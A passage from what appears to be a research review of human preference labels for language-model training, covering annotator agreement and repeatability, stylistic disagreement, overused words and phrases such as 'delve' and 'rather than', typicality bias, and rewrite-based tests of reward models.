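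Few preference studies collect repeat labels. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), people compared an answer that drew on their personal details with one that did not. Ten participants came back three days later and judged 75 of the same pairs again. They preferred the same answer 68.0% of the time. The rate was 73.9% when they had first called one answer much better and 58.6% (17 of 29) when they had called it slightly better. Choosing at random would probably have produced a rate below 50%, because the scale included "about the same" and a switch to it seems to have counted as a change.

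The sample is small, and the researchers had picked pairs with substantial differences in content, so the 58.6% is not a rate for style-only pairs. Still, slight preferences are the closest match to such pairs in these data.

Annotators seem to notice differences in style. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated how similar two responses were. Their ratings correlated at 0.69 for form and only 0.45 for meaning, and stayed stable when the annotators later saw the same pair in reverse order. So when annotators disagree about a pair that differs only in style, it is more likely that they value the difference differently, or don't care about it, than that they missed it.

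### Agreement in well-known datasets

*Tailoring Vaccine Messaging with Common-Ground Opinions* (Stureborg, Chen and colleagues, 2024) compares agreement in its own data with agreement in three earlier datasets. *MindTailor* (2026) cites figures that Zheng and colleagues reported in 2023 for answers to MT-Bench questions. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (de Langis, Walker and colleagues, 2025) and *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) both had new people label samples of Anthropic's helpful and harmless data.

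| Data | Year | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's summarisation data | 2020 | 73% |
| Anthropic's helpful and harmless data | 2022 | 63% |
| InstructGPT | 2022 | 77% |
| MT-Bench answers | 2023 | 63% with ties, 81% without |
| Vaccine messages, first round | 2024 | 57% |
| Vaccine messages, selected raters | 2024 | 73% |
| Anthropic's helpful data, new raters against old labels | 2025 | 59% |
| Anthropic's data, new raters against old labels | 2026 | 56% |

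These rates average clear pairs with near-equal ones. If raters agreed on 89% of clear pairs and guessed on near-equal ones, and 30% of the pairs were near-equal, overall agreement would still be about 77%. None of the rates covers style-only pairs separately.

The rates also compare different people. Anthropic's 63% is agreement between its researchers and crowd workers. Stureborg and colleagues raised their rate from 57% to 73% by inviting back the 8% of workers who did best on a tutorial, paying them more and giving them feedback. But a worker does well on the tutorial by matching the researchers' answers. If the researchers like a certain style, this selection favours workers who like it too, and agreement rises without the labels becoming more typical of users.

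Newer figures for commercial models are scarce. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) cites an analysis that found reports on major models almost stopped describing annotators' backgrounds and training after 2022.

Translation research offers a closer parallel to style-only pairs, since two translations of one text should have the same content. *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?* puts the typical kappa for ranking such pairs at around 0.3. In its own comparison of strong machine translations with professional ones, kappa ranged from 0.13 to 0.32. The raters missed only 6 of 168 planted spam items, so they were paying attention. They probably disagreed because the translations were so close and because they had no guidelines on which errors matter most.

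Agreement also depends on the form of the question. Stureborg and colleagues found 44% agreement when raters scored messages one at a time and 57% when they compared two. *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment* (2025) similarly found that raters agreed more about the two best systems when they saw both translations side by side.

### What raters disagree about

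In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) examined two datasets with several labels per pair. In MultiPref, four people compared each of about 10,000 pairs. In HelpSteer2, which has about 12,000 pairs, three to five people scored each response on its own from 1 to 5. Agreement between annotators was 0.27 for MultiPref and 0.39 for HelpSteer2, measured by quadratically weighted kappa, which penalises large disagreements more than small ones.

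Zhang and colleagues called a pair diverging if annotators disagreed about which response was better, unless all of them had marked a tie or only a slight preference. By this definition, 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs were diverging. The exception excludes many of the pairs that matter most here, such as those where two raters slightly prefer opposite responses because of formality.

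The researchers read 100 diverging pairs from each dataset and developed ten categories of causes for the disagreement, grouped into four classes: underspecified tasks, response style, refusals and errors. A pair can have several causes. Three of the researchers then classified 50 new pairs from each dataset and agreed moderately well, with a kappa of just under 0.6.

| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
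|---|---|---|
| Verbosity | 38% | 44% |
| Format | 20% | 32% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Underspecified task | 20% | 22% |
| Errors | 14% | 24% |

The first four rows make up response style. Because the categories overlap, the share of MultiPref disagreements with at least one stylistic cause could be anywhere from 38% to 82%. Many of these differences also involve more than style as this report uses the word. In the verbosity example, one answer about gold and silver necklaces has 356 words and the other has 53, so the longer one almost certainly contains more information.

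Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from annotators' individual preferences rather than annotation errors. Their evidence only partly supports this, because they inferred the causes by reading the pairs, and no annotator labelled the same pair twice. An annotator who chose the short answer one day might have chosen the long one the next, and the disagreement would still have counted as one about verbosity.

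Their Bradley-Terry reward model, trained on MultiPref's majority labels, gave its favoured response a 79% chance of winning, on average, when annotators agreed on a winner. When most annotators had called the pair a tie, it still gave one response a 66% chance. With a beta of 0.1, a score difference of that size multiplies the odds of the favoured response over the other response by about 760 at the optimum. Training on every annotator's label instead of the majority label lowered the two figures to 67% and 58%.

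The researchers also tested whether small score differences could identify the pairs on which annotators strongly disagreed. They used AUROC, the chance that a method ranks a random contested pair as more contested than a random agreed one. Guessing gives 0.5, and the standard reward models scored between 0.40 and 0.49. An AI judge did no better, picking a winner in 74% of contested MultiPref pairs and 73% of agreed ones. Contested pairs may often differ greatly in length or layout, which can lead a model to score them far apart in either direction.

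Reward models that predict a spread of scores for each response did somewhat better. One that predicts a mean and a variance reached an AUROC of 0.62 on MultiPref and 0.58 on HelpSteer2, with no loss of accuracy in predicting preferences. It would still misjudge many contested pairs.

Later work suggests that conflict between labels can itself lead a reward model to learn style. In early experiments for *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), reward models trained on a mixture of opposite preferences tended to learn spurious cues such as text format. One possible explanation is that the conflicting labels cancelled out on content, which left format as the easiest cue to learn.

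### Whether a label reflects a preference at all

In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026), Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues argue that researchers should ask whether raters have preferences before deciding how to combine those preferences. They draw on survey research going back to 1964, when Philip Converse found that many people's answers to the same political question, asked months apart, varied almost at random. They distinguish four kinds of response.

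| Kind | What the rater does | Test | Suggested treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | Answers without having a preference | Repeat the item later | Exclude it or give it less weight |
| Constructed preference | Forms a judgement on the spot from whatever stands out | Reword the item and keep its meaning | Improve the question and interpret with caution |
| Measurement artifact | Misreads the task or understands it differently | Change the order, interview raters, compare groups | Fix the task or screen raters |
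| Genuine preference | Expresses a real attitude or taste | Check that the answer survives the other tests | Train on it and allow for differences between raters |

Having raters label the same pair again doesn't reveal every artifact. One rater may take "helpful" to mean "professional" while another takes it to mean "easy to follow". Each may choose the same response every time, so their disagreement looks like a difference in taste. The same can happen when raters imagine different audiences.

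To illustrate the categories, Ghafouri and colleagues looked at PRISM, a dataset in which people from many countries rated chatbot responses. They found 44 cases where one person's ratings of an identical response to the same prompt differed by at least 15 points out of 100. One person, for example, rated the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. They classed 25 of the cases as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, 4 as artifacts and 1 as a genuine but unsettled preference.

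The researchers selected only inconsistent cases, so the counts from these 44 don't show how common non-attitudes are. They also classified each case partly by whether they thought its content could support a stable preference. That criterion almost automatically makes greetings non-attitudes, though some people may well care about a greeting's tone.

The test of rewording bears more directly on style. It uses ratings from *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), in which 100 people rated the harmfulness of 150 prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues judged three pairs of prompts to be equivalent, yet 16.7% of the paired ratings for them differed by more than 30 points. One person gave 100 to a request for ways to override a reactor's boron controls and 0 to a reworded version. Wording affected some judgements, although a critic could argue that "ignoring alarms" and suppressing shutdown mechanisms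 are different acts.

The abstract also reports that filtering out highly inconsistent annotators changes the majority harm label for 18.6% of prompts. The counts in the appendix don't match this. Ghafouri and colleagues simulated panels of five raters and compared the majority labels from the full pool with those from its more consistent half. The label changed for 17 of the 150 prompts, or 11.3%. Using only the less consistent half changed it for 11 prompts. The two counts total 28 prompts, or 18.7%, so the published figure is probably the sum of the results from two opposite filters.

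The abstract's 13-point shift in mean ratings has a similar problem. It is the difference between the two halves, so removing the less consistent half would move the overall mean by only about half as much.

The measure of inconsistency is debatable too. It compares how much a person's ratings vary within a theme, such as child harm, with how much they vary across random prompts. Prompts on one theme can differ in severity, so a rater who carefully separates mild requests from serious ones may look inconsistent. The analysis also covers only harm ratings of single prompts, not choices between styles. The finding that more consistent raters were also stricter may still carry over. If people who label register consistently also tend to prefer formal answers, filtering for consistency would make a model more formal.

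Wu tested the stability of preferences by asking fifty people to choose between pairs of AI responses and then explain their choices. On some trials, the explanation page showed the response they had rejected, and they failed to report the switch in 91% of 200 trials. This is weaker evidence against real preferences than it seems, because the page showed only one response and people may have forgotten which text they chose. Some explanations fitted the original choice. Asking the same people to choose again would have been a more direct test of stability.

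### How annotators read

De Langis and colleagues blurred the text of each pair and recorded what raters revealed with the mouse before they chose. Their dataset, PreferRead, contains 1,000 pairs from Anthropic's helpful data, and three of the 300 participants labelled each pair. Agreement between raters, measured by alpha, was 0.25. Raters chose the two options about equally often, so this means two raters agreed on roughly 62% of pairs.

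Raters reread text in 54% of trials. They returned to the chosen response in 38% of trials and to the rejected one in 25%. Raters who agreed with each other reread more often, while those who disagreed switched between the two responses more often. Those who disagreed also read slightly more slowly, at 338 milliseconds per word compared with 315.

A rater who returns once to the preferred answer may be making a final check, while repeated switching suggests indecision. Switching is only associated with disagreement, and the difficulty of the pair could explain both. Still, a developer could use switching to find pairs on which raters have no clear preference, without paying for a second label.

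How much participants re-read was unrelated to how similar the two responses were in meaning. Participants skipped more words towards the end of responses, especially rejected ones. If raters treat style-only pairs the same way, an opening such as "Yep!" could affect the label more than the wording of the last sentence.

### What to do with the disagreement

The best way to treat disagreement about style depends on whether annotators repeat their own choices, which is fairly cheap to measure. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5% to 8% of each annotator's items, at least 20 items apart. On a job with 10,000 labels at 50 cents each, 500 repeats would add $250 and be enough to estimate the overall repeat rate with a standard error of about two percentage points. With 20 repeats from one annotator, the standard error is about ten points, which is too large to judge most annotators individually.

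Averaging works best when raters share a weak preference and their choices are otherwise random, but it needs many labels. If 55% of raters prefer the formal answer, the majority of a five-person panel will favour it only 59% of the time. A developer can instead combine labels across many formal-casual pairs, as training already does. Keeping the vote share also helps. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) counts a tie as half a vote for each side, so three votes for the formal answer, one for the casual answer and one tie give a label of 0.7. Unlike a label that records only which answer won, 0.7 gives the margin a finite target.

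An average preference of 0.5 can come from five tie votes or from an even split between two groups with firm, opposing preferences. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) argues that how developers pool such disagreements determines which valid interpretations a model can learn from.

Modelling each rater separately makes most sense when people are consistent with themselves and differ from one another. In *LiteraryTaste* (Chung, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2025), 60 people each picked the text they preferred in 100 pairs of short creative texts. Models of individual taste predicted these choices with 75.8% accuracy, against 67.7% for a model of collective taste. The gain suggests that people have stable personal tastes, at least in creative writing, where the texts differ in content as well as style. Few annotators of ordinary preference data label enough style-only pairs to be modelled separately, and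 if their tastes weren't stable, such a model would mostly learn noise.

Estimating a group's preferences takes fewer labels per person than estimating an individual's. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025), readers judged the style of excerpts by human experts and by GPT-4o. Readers with graduate training in writing chose GPT-4o's excerpts with a probability of 0.32, compared with 0.53 for other college-educated readers, so a single average would describe neither group well.

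For studying register, grouping readers by demographic traits may be less useful than grouping them by the textual features that predict their choices, as *The Reader is the Metric* (2025) does. In *Who and What?*, Maurer, Linde and Lapesa (2026) studied ratings of harmful language and allowed for differences between individuals. In two datasets, no trait such as age or gender had a clear effect by itself, although some traits mattered in combination with particular kinds of wording.

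Dropping unstable labels makes the most sense when raters have no preference, since DPO can turn a small chance imbalance into a large shift. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* kept only pairs in which one answer was much better, because people so often changed their minds about slight preferences. But a weak preference that most raters share would also produce unstable labels, so this filter could discard most of the evidence about style.

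Agreement filters can also be weaker than they look. *Beyond Correctness* (2025) kept pairs of creative texts only if at least two of three experts favoured the same one. When all three raters must pick a side, at least two always agree, even if they choose at random. Such a filter can therefore remove pairs only if raters may also score the texts equally.

Letting raters answer "no preference" distinguishes those who are indifferent from those who disagree. In *Distill, Debate, Discover* (2026), two people comparing research ideas gave the same answer 44% of the time, but they chose opposite sides in only 10% of cases. In the remaining 46%, one called a tie and the other did not. A forced choice would have turned many of those ties into arbitrary labels. Developers can leave the ties out or train on them with balanced labels.

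People differ in how readily they call a tie. The participants in Chaves and colleagues' tourism experiment rarely did, but other raters may call a tie whenever their preference is slight, which would hide a preference that most of them share. A developer can guard against this by asking raters who report no preference which answer they would pick if they had to, and checking whether those picks split evenly.

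## Experiments on preferences for particular words and constructions

A slight preference that most raters share is hard to see in ordinary preference data because the responses in a pair differ in many ways. Researchers can look for one directly by building pairs that differ mainly in certain words and showing each pair to many people. Juzek and Ward (2025) did this with words such as "nuanced" and "underscore" in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*. The 52.4% preference in the earlier calculations comes from their experiment.

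### Words that preference training may have promoted

Juzek and Ward first compiled a list of words by comparing two versions of a small Meta model. They took 9,853 abstracts of biomedical papers from 2020, before chatbots were in wide use, cut each in half, and had both versions write the second half. Llama 3.2-3B Base has had no preference training, while Llama 3.2-3B Instruct has gone through DPO, but also through instruction tuning and safety training. The Instruct model used 814 words significantly more often than the Base model, and 813 of these were also more common in its text than in the real second halves.

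"Nuanced" rose the most, from 0.6 to 51.4 uses per million words, an increase of 8,342%. Such percentages are sensitive to small changes in the counts. Many words share the base rate of 0.6, and the other base rates near the top of the list are multiples of it, so 0.6 almost certainly represents a single occurrence. If the Base model had written "nuanced" twice, the increase would have been about half as large. "Radar" ranked seventh because a few abstracts were about radar and only the Instruct model repeated the word.

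To make the pairs, the researchers had GPT-4o reduce 50 abstracts to keywords, and had Llama Instruct write 500 new abstracts from each set of keywords. They kept texts of 90 to 110 words and removed any that contained one of 21 words already well known as signs of AI writing, such as "realm". They scored the remaining 8,710 texts by adding up the percentage increases of their words and dividing by 1,000. For each set of keywords, they paired the highest-scoring text with the lowest-scoring one, and they used the 30 pairs with the largest differences in score. The high-scoring texts averaged 105 words and the low-scoring ones 104.

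Technology companies often hire raters in poorer countries, so Juzek and Ward recruited 400 people from countries in the Global South where English is widely used, 90% of them in Africa and the rest in Southeast Asia. Each person chose the abstract they preferred overall in 20 of the pairs. In the 4,039 ratings the researchers kept, people chose the version with more of the listed words 52.4% of the time.

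### How firm the 52.4% is

If the ratings were independent, the standard error would be 0.8 percentage points and 52.4% would be three standard errors above an even split. Juzek and Ward report roughly this result from a chi-square test. But each pair supplied about 135 of the ratings, so if one abstract was better for some unrelated reason, that advantage was counted about 135 times.

The second analysis, a mixed model that allows for differences between pairs and between raters, estimates the same share, 0.524, with a z-statistic of 33.2. However, that statistic tests whether the share differs from zero, not from the 0.5 expected by chance. Dividing 0.524 by 33.2 gives a standard error of 0.016, so a test against 0.5 gives a z of only 1.5. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in eight. The experiment is decent evidence about these 30 pairs but weak evidence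 about such words in general.

The mixed model also gives a variance of 0.104 between raters, which is inconsistent with the reported standard error. With about 213 raters left, a variance that large would push the standard error above 0.022. If the variance is correct, the formula in the previous section implies that a rater would agree with himself about 21 percentage points more often than with someone else, which would suggest strong personal tastes. Repeat ratings of the same pair by the same rater would have settled the matter, but there were none.

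The researchers excluded 187 of the 400 participants, 11 for completing too few items, 158 for failing attention checks and 18 for repeatedly answering too fast. Commercial labelling projects may not catch all such people. If the 187 had clicked at random, including them would have reduced the preference to about 51.3%.

Another weakness is that the two abstracts in a pair share only their keywords. Llama wrote the rest of each abstract, so one may state a clearer finding than the other. Juzek and Ward also looked for sentence patterns that might accompany the listed words. They saw none in the pairs but could not rule them out.

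The results for "nuanced" were the opposite. Raters chose the high-scoring version 46.6% of the time when it contained this word and 54.5% otherwise. Juzek and Ward noticed the split only after collecting the data, and suggest that the word stood out and put people off. This is a problem for their explanation, because "nuanced" is the word whose use rose most in Llama Instruct. Either the raters behind Llama's training data felt differently about the word, or something other than raters' taste increased its use.

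### Dialect, age or haste

The same researchers had found a similar reaction to "delve" in *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?* (Juzek and Ward, 2024). They identified 21 words that ChatGPT overused and that had become much more common in biomedical abstracts. They then had ChatGPT-3.5 write abstracts with and without these words, and 201 people in India chose between them. Overall, people slightly preferred the versions without the words, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.174).

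In half of the 30 pairs, one abstract had "delve" in its first sentence, and people chose the other version about 58% of the time. In the remaining pairs, they chose the version with the overused words about 52% of the time, well within chance. With only 607 relevant ratings, the standard error was two points, too large to detect a preference as small as 52.4%. Forcing ChatGPT to include certain words may also have made the abstracts worse. For the later experiment, the researchers instead selected from texts that Llama had written without such instructions.

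Even if the preference is real, its origin is uncertain. Some commentators suggested that words such as "delve" are more common in the English of the countries where raters live. Juzek and Ward looked for their 21 words in the International Corpus of English and found no variety in which they were especially common. That search could easily have missed a difference, because the corpus has only about a million words for most varieties, and "delve" occurred just 0.58 times per million words in biomedical abstracts from 2020. The preference might also come from raters' age. Raters tend to be young, and most of the overused words were already becoming more common before chatbots, so training may have sped up an ordinary change between generations.

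The task could also be responsible, because someone skimming unfamiliar science under time pressure may take "underscores" as a sign of competent writing. The 2025 experiment removed the fastest ratings, but its limit was 40% of an estimated minimum reading time, roughly 15 seconds for two abstracts, so the remaining raters could still have skimmed.

Hiring raters from more countries would help if the cause is dialect, but would do little if it is haste. Neither experiment had a comparison group, so their results can't distinguish these two explanations. A study that gave the same pairs to readers in Nigeria and Britain, and had half of each group answer a question about the content first, would separate them.

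### "Rather than" in papers and preference data

A preference for individual words does not necessarily extend to whole constructions. *Artificial Epanorthosis* (2026) is about self-correcting phrases, such as "good, indeed excellent". It applies the explanation for word preferences to constructions but acknowledges that this step is an inference.

Zamaraeva, Gude and colleagues (2026), in *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this*, counted the construction "rather than" in 4,744 papers on natural language processing (NLP) from 2019 and 1,821 from 2026. The rate rose about sevenfold, from 0.134 to 0.993 per 1,000 words. They also had OpenAI models write papers from the titles and abstracts of 200 of the 2019 papers. GPT-6-sol used the phrase 1.98 times per 1,000 words, compared with 0.11 in the originals and 0.08 for GPT-4o, a model from 2024.

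One study used four public preference datasets to test whether raters reward particular constructions. It estimated how much a response's odds of being chosen change when the response contains a given construction, controlling for length. An odds ratio of 1 means no change.

| Construction | Uses per 1,000 words, 2019 | 2026 | UltraFeedback (GPT-4) | Tülu 3 (GPT-4o) | HelpSteer2 (people) | HelpSteer3 (people) |
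|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| rather than | 0.134 | 0.993 | 0.99 | 1.09 | 1.37 | 1.24 |
| X, not Y | 0.049 | 0.201 | 1.24 | 0.90 | 1.14 | 1.35 |
| not only … but | 0.079 | 0.119 | 1.39 | 1.14 | 1.41 | 1.13 |
| not X but Y | 0.097 | 0.126 | 0.94 | 0.81 | 1.06 | 1.25 |
| instead of | 0.165 | 0.105 | 0.92 | 0.90 | 1.23 | 1.31 |

An odds ratio of 1.37 means that a response with "rather than" wins about 58% of the time against an equally long one without it. The figure is 55% in the other human-rated dataset and 52% with the GPT-4o labels. These preferences are small, but DPO can amplify them, for the reasons given in the section on the training loss.

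The table suggests that raters' preferences alone don't determine how common a construction becomes. "Not only … but" has odds ratios above 1 in all four datasets, yet its rate in papers rose by only 50%. Human raters favoured "instead of" about as much as "rather than", but "instead of" became rarer. The comparison isn't decisive, because the rates come from scientific papers and the preferences from general chat, and the companies behind the most popular writing assistants don't publish their preference data.

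Answers matched for length can still differ in content. If one answer tells the user to spread hot rice on a tray rather than leave it in the pot, and the competing answer lacks this advice, raters who prefer the first would be rewarding the advice.

### Reward models with and without the clause

To isolate the effect of the "rather than" clause, Zamaraeva and colleagues took 424 sentences from papers and had four Skywork-Reward-V2 reward models score three versions of each: the original, one with the clause deleted, and one with the clause replaced by another of the same length that drew no contrast. The third version controlled for length, since reward models might score longer sentences higher.

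| Reward model | Original over deleted | Equal-length clause over deleted | Original over equal-length clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 0.88 | 0.62 | 0.26 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 0.83 | 0.54 | 0.29 |
| Qwen3 8B | 1.54 | 0.91 | 0.63 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 2.46 | 1.33 | 1.13 |

(Average differences in reward score.)

Between 54% and 70% of the gain came from having any clause in that position. The remaining 30% to 46% is still considerable, since under Bradley-Terry a lead of 0.26 corresponds to a 56% preference and a lead of 1.13 to 76%. Differences in positive or negative tone did not explain this remainder.

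Claude Opus 5.5 wrote one replacement clause per sentence, while the original clause came from a paper whose author knew what needed saying. The reward models may therefore have preferred the originals for their more relevant content. The results for the 2019 sentences slightly support this caution, since only two of the four models clearly preferred the original. All four models come from one family, so they may share biases.

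### Two readers who disagree

Two of the researchers read 1,000 uses of "rather than" without knowing their source and marked each one as annoying, legitimate or unsure. One marked 11.5% of the 2026 uses as annoying and the other marked 8.3%. For 2019, the figures were 1.6% and zero.

The two readers rarely marked the same items as annoying. Of 989 readable items, one reader marked 91 and the other marked 66, but only 19 appeared on both lists. Unrelated choices would have produced an overlap of about six, so the readers agreed more than chance would predict, but Cohen's kappa was only 0.18.

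When the same items came up again later in the task, one reader gave the same label 76% of the time and the other 84%. The two readers agreed with each other 73.6% of the time. Both called most uses legitimate, which inflates these raw agreement rates. For the label "annoying" alone, the researchers report far lower agreement between the two readers than between each reader's first and repeat labels. This suggests that the disagreement comes more from individual differences between the readers than from label noise.

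The evidence is thin, however. Each reader repeated about 80 items, so each rate is uncertain by four or five points. Both readers had also written the study and expected the 2026 uses to annoy them more. They did not know which uses were recent, so this expectation can't easily explain the difference between years, but it may have made them more sensitive to the phrase in general.

### A cost that one comparison cannot show

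The readers' annoyance with the phrase seems to contradict the preference data, in which people favour responses that contain it. Zamaraeva and colleagues conjecture that the difference comes from how much text people judge. In a single response, a phrase such as "a hypothesis rather than a proven result" may look careful and honest. It becomes tiresome only with repetition, which a rater comparing two short answers never sees.

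At the 2026 rate, a 200-word response would contain 0.2 uses on average and seldom more than one. A 2026 paper contains eight on average. If each use has an independent 10% chance of annoying a reader, the chance that at least one of $k$ uses does so is

$$1 - (1 - 0.1)^k$$

The chance that at least one use annoys the reader is 10% for one use and 57% for eight. Using each reader's own rates and the actual counts per paper, the researchers estimated that 51% of 2026 papers contain a use that annoys the first reader and 42% contain one that annoys the second. So a phrase that slightly helps a response win can still annoy a reader in about half the papers in a field. The loss function can't account for this because it treats every pair separately.

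Some evidence suggests that asking a model to be honest makes it use "rather than" more often. UltraFeedback assigned instructions to the responding models at random, and the odds of using "rather than" were 15% higher for models told to be honest than for models told to be helpful. Because the assignment was random, this result is causal. However, it shows the effect of an instruction in the prompt, and training on honesty ratings could work differently.

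No study has tested this conjecture directly. Researchers could do so by asking raters to choose between two sets of twenty responses, only one of which repeats the habit. The results for "nuanced" and "delve" also suggest that raters can eventually come to penalize a word even in single comparisons, once they have seen it too often elsewhere. Labels collected before and after that point would then disagree, even if they came from the same people.

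### A preference for typical text

Raters may also have a more general preference for whatever sounds familiar. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, call this typicality bias and relate it to psychological findings that people like text they can process easily. They measure typicality by the probability that a base model, trained only to predict text, gives to a response. The reward then has two parts:

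$$r(x,y) = u(x,y) + \alpha \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

Here $u$ is the response's real usefulness and $\alpha$ is the weight that raters give to typicality.

To estimate $\alpha$, the researchers used HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated each response separately for correctness and helpfulness. They formed 6,874 pairs in which both responses answered the same prompt and had the same correctness rating. They used logistic regression on the difference in average log-probability per token to predict which response had the higher helpfulness rating. The estimate of $\alpha$ was 0.57 with Llama 3.1 405B as the base model and 0.65 with GLM 4.5, each with a standard error of 0.07.

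The researchers' table shows an effect of 17 to 19 percentage points over two standard deviations of typicality, from one below the average to one above, although they describe it as the effect per standard deviation. A response one standard deviation more typical than the other response wins about 59% of the time, 9 points above an even split. That 9-point advantage is still larger than the preference Juzek and Ward found.

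Some of this apparent preference for more probable text may reflect other qualities. Two equally correct answers can differ in completeness or clarity, and badly written text is both less helpful and less probable. The regression doesn't control for length either. Later words in a long answer are often easier to predict, so longer answers may have a higher average probability, and raters tend to like longer answers. In four other datasets, the chosen response was the more probable one in 54% to 62% of pairs, but those comparisons didn't control for correctness, and GPT-4 labeled one of the datasets.

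Zhang and colleagues argue that this bias causes mode collapse, the loss of variety in a model's answers after training. Substituting their reward into the exact solution from the first section gives

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)^{\gamma}\; e^{\,u(x,y)/\beta}, \qquad \gamma = 1 + \frac{\alpha}{\beta}$$

If many responses are equally good, the last factor is the same for all of them, so training raises their starting probabilities to the power $\gamma$. Suppose a model tells one of two equally good jokes 60% of the time and the other 40%. If $\alpha$ is 0.57 and $\beta$ is 0.1, then $\gamma$ is 6.7, and after training the model tells the first joke 94% of the time.

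But the formula uses the probability of the whole response, while the regression used the average per token. For a response of $n$ tokens, the measured weight must be divided by $n$, so $\gamma$ becomes $1 + \alpha/(n\beta)$. With 200 tokens this is 1.03, and jokes of that length would stay at about 60:40. The regression shows that raters may favour typical text, but not that the bias is strong enough to explain much of the lost variety in long answers.

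Typicality bias also can't explain the overuse of words like "nuanced". The Base model almost never wrote that word, and raising its probabilities to a power above 1 would make rare words rarer. A preference for typical text can coexist with a preference for such words, because one unusual word barely changes the average probability of a 105-word abstract.

### Checking the stages of training

Some developers release a version of their model after each stage of training, so researchers can check when a habit appears. Zamaraeva and colleagues used three versions of Tülu 3 8B, an open model, to write papers: those released after supervised fine-tuning (training on example answers), after DPO, and after a final stage of reinforcement learning.

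| Source of titles and abstracts | After supervised fine-tuning | After DPO | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 papers from 2019 | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.04 |
| 46 papers from 2026 | 0.44 | 0.22 | 0.21 |

(Uses of "rather than" per 1,000 words in first drafts.)

Use of the phrase does not rise consistently after DPO. Each version produced only about twenty to thirty uses, so the test could have missed a modest increase. GPT-4o's labels in the Tülu 3 data also favoured the phrase only slightly. Still, this is the most direct evidence on the question, and it counts against the idea that preference training always promotes the phrase. The researchers suggest that the cause is the preference data and objectives of commercial models, which outsiders can't inspect.

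*Not X, but When* (2026) found a similar divide in Mandarin. Commercial models used the Mandarin equivalent of "not X but Y" between 2.4 and 8.7 times per 10,000 characters, compared with 0.9 in human writing. Ten of twelve open checkpoints, which included versions of Tülu and OLMo trained with DPO, stayed below 0.5.

Other habits appear earlier in training. *The One-Word Census* (2026) asked OLMo 3.1 32B to "pick a word" about 200 times at each stage. The base model never answered "serendipity", but the model did so 14% of the time after supervised fine-tuning, 7% after DPO and 2% after reinforcement learning. *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) also found that the style by which detectors recognise AI text was generally strongest after supervised fine-tuning. An exception relevant to Juzek and Ward's results was OLMo's scientific abstracts,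 where removing this style lowered the detection rate by 22 points after DPO but only 9 after supervised fine-tuning.

The loss of variety also depends on the model. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) compared two lines of Olmo 3. The Think line lost 62% of the base model's diversity during supervised fine-tuning, while the Instruct line lost 38% at that stage and had its sharpest drop during DPO. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that some models are more varied than the text they should imitate, so a loss of variety isn't inevitable.

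These results weaken the case that preference labels are the main source of AI-sounding prose, but the labels could still contribute indirectly. The examples for supervised fine-tuning often come from other language models, and Olmo 3's Think line was trained on examples from two. If one model acquired a habit from preference labels, another model fine-tuned on its output could pick it up before being trained on any preference pairs.

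## Rewriting tests of reward models and AI judges

A finished model's habits can come from any stage of its training, so reward models are better for studying the effect of preference labels. However, reward models may also keep associations from the language models they started as.

Researchers test reward models with counterfactual rewrites. They have a language model rewrite a response to change one property and keep the rest, then see which version scores higher. If the formal rice answer scores higher than a casual version with the same advice, the wording must be responsible. Researchers can then show both versions to people to see whether they share the preference. The dialect tests and the "rather than" test described earlier used versions of this design. It also works for AI judges, which are general language models prompted to choose the better of two responses.

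Comparing the average scores of formal and casual responses in an existing dataset would be simpler, but if the formal responses were also more accurate, the difference in scores would include the effect of accuracy as well as formality.

### Why researchers rewrite twice

A rewrite rarely changes only one feature of an answer. For example, a language model that makes a casual answer formal will usually also correct its spelling, and a reward model that penalises typos will then score the formal version higher partly because it has fewer of them.

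Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, correct for this by rewriting twice. The first rewrite turns the casual answer into a formal one, and the second turns the result back into a casual one. They compare the two rewrites with each other and leave out the original. Suppose the original scores $s$, formality adds $f$ and the accidental tidying adds $t$. The first rewrite scores $s+f+t$ and the second scores $s+t$, so

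$$\text{first rewrite} - \text{original} = f + t, \qquad \text{first rewrite} - \text{second rewrite} = f$$

The researchers checked the method on a property that should not affect the score, whether a film review starts with a vowel. They added typos only to the reviews that started with one. One of these reviews scored −7.6. GPT-4o's first rewrite started with a consonant, had no typos and scored −5.6. The second rewrite started with a vowel again and also scored −5.6. Comparing the original with the first rewrite would suggest that an initial vowel lowers the score by two points, while comparing the two rewrites correctly gives zero. Over the whole dataset, the single-rewrite estimate became more wrong as the share of misspelt words rose, while the double-rewrite estimate stayed near zero.

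The cancellation depends on two assumptions. The language model has to make the same kinds of accidental change in both directions, and those changes have to add the same amount to the score whether the text is formal or casual. The first assumption is doubtful for register, because a model may add a condition when it makes the rice answer formal and drop it when it makes the answer casual again. The condition's effect on the score would then be counted as an effect of formality. The first assumption is more plausible for spelling, because GPT-4o corrects spelling in both directions.

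On real reward models, the double rewrite gave much smaller effects for length and complexity than a simple comparison of responses with and without each property. Reber and colleagues suggest that the well-known length bias of reward models may be mainly an artefact of the simple comparison.

### People and reward models on the same rewrites

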